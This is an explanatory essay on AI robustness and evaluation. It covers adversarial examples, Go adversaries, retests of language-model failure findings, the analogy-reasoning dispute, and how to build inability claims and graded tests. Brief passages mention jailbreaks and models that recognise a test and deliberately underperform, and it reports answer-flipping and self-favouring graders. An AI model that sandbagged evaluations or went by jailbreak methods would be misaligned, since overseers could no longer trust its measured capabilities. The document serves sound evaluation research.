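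The failures on tiny changes were harder to fix. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. For each pixel, they calculated which direction of change would mislead the network most, then shifted the pixel in that direction by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Random noise of the same size would hardly ever do this.

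Researchers proposed many defences, but most failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making it hard to calculate alterations that would mislead the network. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. Training on altered images does protect networks, but mostly against alterations of the same kind. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported that the best networks still classified about 74% of small photographs correctly under a standard attack, compared with about 90% for people. They estimated that closing the gap with larger networks alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

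### A moved paddle and a gloved hand

In 2015, DeepMind's game-playing program DQN scored about 13 times as much as a professional games tester at Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Some observers were impressed that it dug a tunnel through the bricks and sent the ball behind them, as skilled players do.

In their paper *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) at the company Vicarious tested a successor called A3C. They trained it on the normal game, then moved the paddle up slightly or put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen. A person would adapt to either change within seconds, but A3C did very badly. The researchers were promoting Vicarious's own system, which did much better. That system received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so the comparison wasn't entirely even, but this doesn't affect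 the finding that A3C failed.

One explanation is that A3C was trained with the paddle at only one height, so nothing penalised a method that worked only there. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, showed that standard techniques against overfitting helped DQN with modified versions of Atari games. A more direct remedy is to vary the conditions during training.

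OpenAI took that approach with the robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). It trained the hand's control network entirely in simulation, varying the cube's size, the friction and many other conditions over wider and wider ranges. The real hand could still make most of the moves with a rubber glove on or two fingers tied together, though not as well as at its best.

OpenAI also reported the results by difficulty, which was unusual for a headline demonstration. In ten attempts at each level, the hand succeeded about 60% of the time on easier scrambles, which take 15 face turns to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest ones, which take 26. The hand may have done worse on the harder scrambles only because they took more turns. If slips are independent, a 60% chance of completing 15 turns implies about a 96.7% chance of completing each one. At that rate, the hand would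 complete all 26 turns about 41% of the time, and two or fewer successes in ten attempts would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, called OpenAI's announcement misleading. He argued that readers would think a neural network had worked out how to solve the cube, when a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had supplied the sequence of turns. The cube also contained sensors that reported the positions of its faces, and the robot hand usually failed on a full scramble. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the algorithm and had deliberately used the network for seeing and handling the cube, the part that was difficult for machines.

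The two sides barely disagreed on the facts. Most people would take "solving Rubik's Cube" to mean working out which turns to make, which the experiment didn't test. It did support a claim about handling the cube, and OpenAI had published the 20% success rate, so anyone could see how limited that skill still was. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

AI systems had outplayed the best humans at Go for years when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues) appeared in 2022. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. Their first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under computer scoring rules. Go players objected that this was a technicality, because KataGo would have won under the rules people use. The researchers then trained a version that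 won without the technicality.

In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The new program let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of its groups and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until the ring was beyond saving. The program won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it would lose to an ordinary amateur. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play, the Financial Times reported in 2023.

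KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two others. One trained the program repeatedly against new attackers, and the other used a different type of network. Each repair stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three repaired programs. Most of these attackers again used some form of ring.

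### Fifty findings, tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about failures in language models, from counting errors to flattery and cultural bias. For each finding, they ran the original set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line of the effect against release date. They then divided the trend line's value for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as before and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

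| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, arithmetic in other bases, invented references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Questions that combine two facts, invented software packages, jailbreaks |
| Persisting | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models that grade texts favour their own, praise follows the user's preference, "random" numbers are uneven |

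In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. The finding would count as expired at 11%, a fifth of that rate, which would still be far too many for a bibliography. The recent models did much better than that, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. But a finding can expire while some models still show a strong effect. If 18 of the 20 models had lost an effect completely and two still had it at full strength, the average effect would be a tenth of its original size.

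The findings that expired lasted about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature. The tendency to overcomplicate simple maths problems was gone about six weeks after publication.

Developers will have heard of these widely cited findings and had a reason to fix the failures. Obscure failures probably last longer. Some of the shrinkage may also have occurred without any improvement in the models, because a researcher who tries several models and writes up the most striking failure will usually find a smaller effect on the next model, even one of the same age. But this can't explain a steady decline from the 2024 models to the 2026 models, which the trend lines are meant to detect.

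### Could old questions make a failure look cured?

Queen and Zou reused the original prompts, which had been public for months or years when the newer models were in training, so contamination may account for some of the improvement. "How many r's are in strawberry?" is so well known that the answer "three" is weak evidence that a model can count letters. Better tests would be "refrigerator", which has four r's, or a deliberate misspelling such as "strawberrry", for which a model that answers "three" is probably reciting the answer to the original question.

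The findings that no longer hold were mostly about failures of capability, while those that persisted or grew stronger were mostly about preferences and judgements. Real improvement would produce this pattern, but so would memorising leaked answers, because questions of taste have no right answer to memorise.

However, leakage does not easily explain several of the expired findings. Models used to pass on private details from meeting summaries, decline to answer more often in Arabic than in English, and prefer abstracts written by AI. None of these tests has an answer key of the usual kind. Memorising the 2023 prompts wouldn't help much with references either, since the model has to find real works for each topic. Leakage therefore probably accounts for some of the expired reasoning findings and few of the others. Someone could check by writing new items for each finding and running them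 alongside the old ones, as Scale AI did for school maths problems with GSM1k.

The study has not gone through peer review. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post with almost the same title, Turner (2026) points out that months of review might have made the study's own results stale. He cites an April 2026 paper which reports that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain biology questions, but which tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. By contrast, Julia Powles of UCLA argues in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that peer-reviewed studies are needed. Reviewers might well have asked Queen and Zou for fresh items.

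### How small a change is enough

Earlier systems could fail after tiny changes. An image classifier relabeled a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to see, and the game-playing agent A3C failed at Breakout when researchers shifted the paddle's position slightly. Edits this minor rarely have such large effects on current language models. Changing the names and numbers in school math problems typically lowered even 2024 models' scores by only a few points.

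Researchers searched for the change that fooled the image network, while most edits to text problems are made without a search. If a model has a 3% chance of failing after any one edit, and its failures are independent, someone who tries 20 edits has about a 46% chance of finding at least one that makes it fail. The old image classifiers would look much sturdier if tested with random noise, and today's models look worse when an opponent picks the edit. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, usually come from such a search, and Queen and Zou class them as weakened rather than expired.

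### Who could have predicted it

McCarthy could predict MYCIN's mistake by looking at what its rules covered, and the HANS team guessed the shortcut before they built the test. Nobody seems to have predicted KataGo's weakness against rings of stones, even though people had studied its games for years. A program trained to find weaknesses had to discover it before people could understand and use it.

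Language models are closer to KataGo in this respect, because nobody can find their gaps by reading a list of rules, and their wide range of skills encourages false confidence. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their view of a model's abilities after seeing it answer one question. It found that when the stakes are high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a smaller one on the questions people would trust it with, because its successes lead people to expect too much of it.

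Some current failures follow a pattern that a user can learn. On Google's exam of easy questions, for instance, most of the leading models' errors involved reading an image.

### Whether a repair carries over

The reading program that learned to ignore the last sentence is the clearest example of a repair that didn't transfer, and the repairs to the Go programs didn't transfer much better. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe the same problem in language models in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They report that when developers reduce a model's cognitive biases in one context, the biases often come back in another.

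Another possible example is a model's willingness to abandon a right answer. Queen and Zou count this failure as expired in cases where a user challenges the answer. *Who Flips?* tested models that had answered a multiple-choice question correctly by giving them a coherent argument for a wrong option, without overt social pressure. Seven frontier models switched to the wrong answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases. This isn't quite the same failure, since a thoughtful person will sometimes change their mind after a good argument. Even so, a user who had read only that the problem had expired would be surprised by a switch rate as high as 97.3%.

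A language model that learns to write out its steps can do so on all sorts of problems, an advantage the earlier systems lacked. Training on thousands of ring positions, for example, only improved KataGo's defence against rings. This advantage may explain why, within a few years, models stopped failing at tasks as different as letter counting, arithmetic in unusual bases and finding a fact in the middle of a long text. Developers may also have fixed each failure separately, with its own training examples, but they publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell.

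### Whether more capable models lose the failure

More accurate image classifiers depended less on backgrounds, but KataGo, a Go program far better than any human, could still lose to opponents that captured its ring-shaped groups of stones. Being good at the usual version of a task helps with an altered version only if the training also covers the weakness that the alteration exposes.

Language models have improved quickly on some weaknesses and slowly on others. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on its easy questions within six months. Progress has been much slower on tasks that a user spreads over several messages. Philippe Laban and his team found that models lost 39% of their performance when the instructions arrived in pieces instead of all at once. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*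 reports that the loss was still 33% in these newer models. Performance on Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

An upgrade can also make a model more robust in one way and less robust in another. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu et al.) compared successive versions of several older models on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but did worse than both on the tests of misclassification and hallucination. The Llama 3 models did much worse overall, and larger models weren't reliably more robust.

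The three findings that grew stronger are a reminder that training can make a model's behavior worse. If users reward agreement, for example, a developer who trains on their ratings may get a model that praises whatever they already like. Models' preference for their own writing matters especially to evaluators, because many now use one language model to grade another's answers.

Failures can also persist in practice after they are fixed in the newest models. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told Nature that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, UA.News reports. He thinks this is probably because more people are using language models, and not always the latest ones.

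## Whether failure on a variant shows that the capability is missing

When a system fails on an altered task, critics often conclude that it never had the ability its original score suggested. Suppose a model solves "23 + 34" but gets "the sum of twenty-three and thirty-four" wrong. The argument that it cannot add has four premises:

1. The reworded problem requires only the ability to add.
2. A system that could add would solve it.
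3. The model failed to solve it.
4. Nothing else explains the failure.

A model that fails an addition problem written in number words may still be able to add. It might have trouble with number words, or it might have slipped, as people who can add sometimes do. The answer key might be wrong, or the software might have cut off the answer. If none of these explanations applies, the model cannot add. Researchers have run into nearly all of these problems in a dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy.

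### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 a range of analogy problems without training it on them. It matched or beat people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems.

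Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. They gave it puzzles that used a made-up alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and skipped a letter. In that alphabet, if x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle. It did well only at sorting letters and removing a repeated one, where the answer uses letters already in the question. Webb had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too, but 121 students did about as well on them as on the originals.

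Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with three GPT models and several hundred people. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols. Some puzzles also had one or more complications, such as applying the change to numbers or to letters in reverse order. A separate test involved filling the gap in a three-by-three grid of digits. The gap had always been at the bottom right, and the researchers moved it or replaced the digits with symbols.

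| Problems | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles, no twist | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| Letter puzzles, one twist | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| Letter puzzles, three twists | 26.0 | 19.5 |
| Digit grids, original | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Digit grids, gap moved | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| Digit grids, symbols for digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |

The figures for the letter puzzles combine results from the normal and altered alphabets. On puzzles without a twist, altering the alphabet hardly changed people's accuracy but lowered the models' accuracy, most of all with symbols. The contrast was clearest on the digit grids, where GPT-4 scored almost 10 points above people on the originals and 29 points below them when the gap moved.

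### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests more than analogy, because a solver also has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models are bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to look up the positions, and it did about as well as people. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles that moved one letter along and 30 of 60 that skipped a letter. It did equally well with a new alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

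This reply relies on the distinction between having an ability (competence) and showing it (performance). Firestone (2020) explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that psychologists have long needed this distinction to study infants and animals. Babies may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they evidently expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but no grammar.

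In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested again. The babies then succeeded, while Nim's second failure made it much more likely that he lacked the capacity for language. The experiment with code followed the same plan but changed two things at once. The prompt for plain GPT-4 allowed only the answer, whereas the version with code wrote long explanations first. Some of the improvement may have come from reasoning in writing, which would have helped even if counting had never been the problem.

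Lewis and Mitchell object that the puzzles don't require counting. To continue a sequence, a solver needs to know which letter comes next, not its position in the alphabet. They had tested the models on this, and GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous one correctly 97% of the time even where letters had moved. If each puzzle needed five look-ups, each with a 3% chance of error, GPT-4 should still have solved about 86% of the puzzles.

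That makes difficulty with counting a poor explanation for failures on the puzzles that move one letter along. However, the check tested one look-up at a time, while the puzzles required the model to find the rule, apply it to new letters and answer straight away.

The puzzles that skip a letter are harder to judge. On one type, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten wrong because it treated the letters as neighbours without checking. Webb and colleagues see this as more evidence of trouble with counting, but noticing that a letter has been skipped is arguably part of seeing the analogy. The two sides disagree partly about what "reasoning by analogy" includes, and more experiments with letters cannot settle that.

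Difficulty with counting can't explain the failures on digit grids, because moving the gap doesn't add anything to count. GPT-4 could also say where the gap was in all nine positions. But a language model is trained to continue text, and the missing digit came next only in the original grids. The new grids may therefore understate the model's ability, or the original ones may have overstated it. Asking the model to explain the rule for each row before answering would help show which is true.

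### Extra demands and weaker models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the term "task demands" for challenges that come with a test but are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, turning a sum into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the sum itself harder.

Researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each ability. For grammar, the less demanding test was whether the model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding test, the model was given both sentences in a prompt and had to say which was more grammatical. Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference tended to be smaller for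 larger models. The researchers also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

Guessing may account for part of this. In the analogy experiment, the less demanding version let the model choose from a list of answers. A model with no ability would get a quarter of the items right by choosing at random from four options, but would almost never produce the right answer without the list. In the weakest models, this gap would look like a large effect of task demands. Guessing is less of a concern in the grammar experiment because both versions offer two options, but the statistical support for that result is weaker (p = 0.046), and in two of the model families the difference hardly changed with model size.

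If the pattern holds for today's much larger models, extra demands are a less convincing explanation for their failures than for a small model's. That explanation still needs to be checked in each case, as with the Tower of Hanoi, where answers grew too long to write out.

### People who fail the same test

A system with the ability probably wouldn't always pass, either. People solved only 26% of the letter puzzles with three twists, even though people can reason by analogy. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". Expecting a model never to be distracted by an irrelevant sentence may be an example.

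Testing people on the same variants is a good way to check whether a variant is simply harder, especially if the evaluator compares changes in accuracy as well as scores. When the gap in the digit grids moved, GPT-4's accuracy fell 33 points and people's rose almost 6. The variant was no harder for people, so the model's loss needs another explanation. But when Lewis and Mitchell combined symbols with one twist in the letter puzzles, people's accuracy also dropped substantially, so a model's failure on those puzzles is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

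The conditions for people and models should also be comparable, and in these experiments they weren't quite. People had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 letter puzzles, or around two minutes each, while the models had to answer without writing anything down first. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits or giving people machine-like ones, and fitting the task to each kind of system where necessary. Researchers could give people a few seconds per puzzle here, or let the models think in writing.

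Even a perfectly fair comparison is limited evidence that a capability is missing. Hodel and West point out that adults would beat children on these puzzles, although children can reason by analogy. They used their human results only to show that the altered puzzles were reasonable, not as evidence about whether GPT-3 can reason by analogy.

An ability can also be partial. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, the study that included base-9 addition, the models still did better than chance on most of the tasks under the changed rules. The researchers concluded that the models' success depended at least partly on habits that don't transfer. That qualified conclusion describes such a result better than a verdict that the model can or cannot do the task.

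### Wrong answers that follow a rule

Sometimes it isn't clear that the model failed. Suppose [a d c b e] changes to [a b c d e], and the solver has to change [m j k l i] in the same way. The expected answer is [i j k l m], because the first change put the letters in order. But that change also swapped the second and fourth letters, so someone who follows that rule will answer [m l k j i].

Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 wrong answers from GPT-4 with code followed a valid alternative rule. Counting those as correct would raise its score across the two sets of puzzles from 58% to 78%. Lewis and Mitchell reply, reasonably, that people usually agree on the best answer to such puzzles, so a less obvious rule is a worse answer even if it fits. People also used alternative rules in 39% of their errors, so more generous marking would raise their scores too. How the answers are marked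 therefore affects claims about what GPT-4 can do more than it affects the comparison with people.

### Ruling out other explanations

No evaluator can rule out every other explanation for a failure, and some are as ordinary as the wording of the question. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared small open models' scores on original questions with their average scores over many rewordings. The scores differed systematically in 38 of 56 comparisons, by up to 15 points and in either direction. A model may therefore score lower on one reworded version only because that wording suits it badly, or because the original wording suited it unusually well.

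The argument is more convincing when only one explanation fits the pattern of failures. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that altered tasks reveal a lack of robust competence. The evidence includes a test of whether GPT-4 understood that people can hold false beliefs. The model scored zero on two of five versions but nearly 100% on slightly different ones.

Fodor's best example concerns BERT, an older language model. Researchers trained it on logic problems until it solved new ones from the same source almost perfectly. They then generated problems of the same kind with a different procedure, and BERT's accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance. The format and the rules of logic were the same, so the new problems added no task demands. The researchers also found the statistical cues that BERT had been using in the training problems, so they did not have to infer a missing ability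 from the failure alone.

Other parts of Fodor's case have held up less well. Fodor relies on the large drop in models' scores when irrelevant clauses were added to school maths problems, but many of those problems turned out to be ambiguous. Reasoning models were so new in February 2025 that Fodor had to argue mostly from theory that they wouldn't generalise much better. The leading models' later scores on ARC-AGI-3's private games count against that prediction, though developers may have trained the models on similar games.

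In a 2021 paper later published as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the language researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers who want to correct hype sometimes describe failures too broadly, or cite the failures of outdated systems as if they applied to current ones. This can leave people unprepared for harm from systems that are more capable than they had been told.

Failures can also mislead researchers about a whole type of system. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that networks might not need feedback connections, which send signals back to earlier stages of processing, for certain visual reasoning tasks. Some researchers had suggested that these connections were necessary.

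Bowman's and Fodor's warnings are compatible, because robust competence requires more than the ability to succeed under some conditions. Repeated failure on fair variants is good evidence that a model isn't robust, and a user who will meet such variants should not rely on it. To show that the model lacks the ability altogether, an evaluator also has to try removing the likely obstacles, as the researchers did with Nim. By that standard, the analogy experiments show that the GPT models of 2023 could not reliably solve altered puzzles when they had to answer immediately, but not that they were unable to reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work.

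### What success on every variant leaves open

If a system without the ability would fail some variant, then one that passes every variant must have it, but tests cover only some variants. A model that passes 50 variants without a mistake could still have a true failure rate of almost 6% on variants of that kind. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 variants, all passed. These limits don't apply to kinds of variant that nobody tried. For example, KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was discovered only when a program searched for weaknesses.

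All the variants may also share a clue that the evaluator hasn't noticed. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, Mitchell describes a program that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but was partly relying on rulers, which appeared more often in the pictures of malignant growths. Rotating the photographs or changing their brightness would have left the rulers in place, so the program could have passed many such tests. Removing the rulers would have exposed the problem, but an evaluator would only think to do that if they already suspected the rulers.

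Even real and reliable success on a task doesn't show how a model did it. Fodor cites a study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments from abstracts better than human experts did. Other researchers then trained models on neuroscience articles with every character in reverse order, and these did slightly better than models trained on normal text. The models had probably not learned what a scientist learns from reading an article. This matters much more for a claim that they understand neuroscience as people do than for a claim that they can predict results.

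No number of failures proves that a model could never solve a certain kind of problem, but one success on a difficult new problem shows that it can, at least once, provided the answer was neither leaked nor easy to guess. However, a few failures are enough to refute the claim that a model is always right, which no number of successes can prove.

### Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous

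Developers and governments sometimes need to claim that a model can't do something, such as break into a company's network on its own. If a badly designed test hides a model's ability to do this, the developer may release it without the necessary safeguards. That would be more serious than underestimating GPT-4's ability to reason by analogy in a few papers, as researchers did if counting hid that ability.

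Evaluators can't check such a claim by letting the model attack a real company, and a full imitation may be expensive to build, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out how an argument from inability could work for cyber attacks. The evaluator identifies ways the model could cause serious harm, chooses proxy tasks for each, and shows that the model fails them. The proxies should be easier than the real attack, so a model that fails them would presumably fail the attack too. For example, a model that can't break into a small, undefended network is unlikely to break into a large one with a security team.

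Passing an easy proxy task does not show that a model can carry out the real attack, but the developer can no longer cite the model's inability as evidence that it is safe. The developer must then test the model on something harder or rely on other protections, such as limiting who can use it.

The argument works only if failure on an easier task predicts failure on a harder one. Language models sometimes fail easier tasks but succeed at harder ones. For example, leading models make mistakes on elementary questions about pictures. An evaluator should therefore include in the proxy only what the real attack also requires. If the model fails because it misreads a screenshot, and a real attacker could work entirely in text, the failure is not reassuring. It is also not reassuring if the model refused, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, since an attacker may find a way around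 either.

An attacker may also accept a low success rate. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, someone who can keep trying without getting caught would need only a few more attempts.

### Half an attack in one model, a whole one in the next

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated computer network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs.

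An average of 16 steps is compatible with very different margins of safety. Suppose the steps come in a fixed order, a run ends at the first failure, and every step has the same chance of success. A model with a 95.3% chance at each step would complete 16 steps on average and finish the attack in more than a fifth of its runs. Raising the chance per step by one percentage point, to 96.3%, would increase that share to 30%.

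Another model might reach the same average by getting stuck at step 17 every time. It would never finish alone, but it might complete the rest if a person helped it past that step. Because the average alone doesn't show how far the model is from completing the task, a claim of inability should report where each run stopped and whether the model could continue from later starting points.

Three successes in ten runs is also a rough measurement, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time, so the model's seven failures provide little reassurance.

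The same problem arises with time horizons. Suppose a harmful task would take an expert 40 hours, and a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours. The task is eight times as long as the horizon, but with a slope of 0.58, the value for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's formula still gives the model a 23% chance of success. The formula is only a guide that far beyond the horizon, but this result is a reason to base the margin on the highest acceptable success rate rather than the 50% point.

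A margin also shrinks with time. If the horizon in this example doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours within a year. A statement about what "current AI" can't do would then be wrong, even though the old model would be no more capable. Even a statement about one named model can go out of date, because somebody may build a better harness or allow it more attempts. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

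A claim of inability should name the model, the tools, the budget and the date the claim expires unless somebody repeats the test. That date should come well before models are expected to gain the capability, since the next model may improve faster than the trend. A new model or a major change to the harness should end the claim at once, even before that date.

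## How to set up and report a graded test

Suppose a warehouse company wants to know whether a language model can solve multi-step scheduling problems. That claim is too vague to test, since it could cover anything from two deliveries to a national railway timetable. The evaluator first has to decide which problems count, how often the model must succeed and what help it may have. One possible version is:

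*With up to 12 lorries and two workers, the model finds a shortest unloading schedule on at least 90% of attempts, without running code.*

It is best to write down what counts as success before the test, because it is tempting to redefine it once the results are in. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also calls it best practice to review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before anyone connects to the model. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

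The evaluator should also say what the claim leaves out, such as workers with different skills or lorries that arrive late. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends this, based on a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness".

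### One seed item and its versions

Here is a possible seed item. Two workers have to unload three lorries. Each lorry takes one worker two hours, nobody can help that worker, and a worker who starts a lorry must finish it before doing anything else. When all three lorries are empty, one worker spends an hour checking the stock. How soon can they finish?

The answer is five hours. The workers unload two lorries at the same time, one of them unloads the third, and then somebody checks the stock. The evaluator can turn this problem into four more.

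| Version | Change | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | 5 hours |
| Equally hard | Two mechanics service three buses, with the same times and rules | 5 hours |
| Easier | Only two lorries | 3 hours |
| Harder | Five lorries that take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Solution-changing | Both workers can unload the same lorry, which halves its time | 4 hours |

Some wrong answers can suggest which method the model used. In the harder version, one worker should take both three-hour lorries while the other takes the three two-hour ones. A model that always sends a free worker to the longest remaining lorry will answer eight hours. In the solution-changing version, an answer of five hours suggests the model used the old method.

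A model can also get the right answer through a shortcut. The five lorries need 12 hours of work, so a model could halve that, add an hour for the stock check and get the correct time of seven hours without finding a schedule. This shortcut works more often with more lorries, because there are more ways to split the work evenly. The evaluator should therefore ask for the schedule as well as the time, and use a program to check that the schedule follows the rules and is as short as possible. Even 12 lorries can be divided between two workers in only 4,096 ways, so a program can try them all.

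The seed items should resemble the company's real problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator maths exam whose examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam may not predict how it handles awkward numbers. If real lorries take an hour and 35 minutes, the evaluator should draw times from the company's records instead of using only whole hours.

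The seeds also have to stay unpublished. NIST, the US standards agency, set up a programme in July 2026 to test models on data that it keeps out of their training. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The company will have to write its own tests for lorries.

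### Checking the problems with people

A small omission can give a problem a second correct answer. Suppose the seed item said only that one worker at a time can unload a lorry. One worker could then leave a lorry half empty after an hour and start on the third, and the other worker could finish the half-empty one later. All three would be empty after three hours, and the whole job would take four. A grader using the answer key would mark this correct answer wrong.

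Such mistakes are common when a language model writes the versions. Golsefid generated 5,673 candidate items for the study that altered school maths problems at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them, more than a fifth. Language models also did many of the checks, and Golsefid acknowledges that a sample of their judgements still needs to be compared with people's.

For the lorry test, the evaluator could ask several people to solve each problem. If half of them answer four hours and half answer five, the problem needs rewording. Each person should see only one version of a seed, because someone who has just solved the three-lorry problem has a head start on the other versions. These human results also provide a baseline for the model. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included such a baseline.

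People's results can also show whether the ladder is in the right order. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report, describes results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty even for people. In the lorry test, it would help to record the number of lorries, whether taking the longest lorry first works, and how many people solved the problem.

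A model might find the right schedule and then lose the point by writing it in the wrong format. To check this, the evaluator can give the model a finished schedule and ask it only to copy it into the required format. If the model often fails, formatting errors account for some of its lost points.

### Settings that can move a score by 15 points

The evaluator then has to hold the prompt, the harness and the output limit constant, since these can affect scores as much as the edits do. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA-Diamond varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

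The company that runs an open model can matter even more. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, and it scored around 80% with some and below 40% with others. Causes of such gaps include cut-off or empty responses, settings that don't reach the model, and output limits lower than the provider advertises. An evaluator who ran the seeds through one provider and the variants through another might find a large drop that the edits didn't cause.

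For the lorry test, the output limit must leave room for the longest schedule and the reasoning before it. The evaluator should count cut-off answers separately from wrong ones. Doing so would have settled part of the argument over the Tower of Hanoi. A small trial run can catch such problems before the full test. The Network advises keeping complete logs and recording the model version, provider, prompt templates, sampling settings and exact version of the test code.

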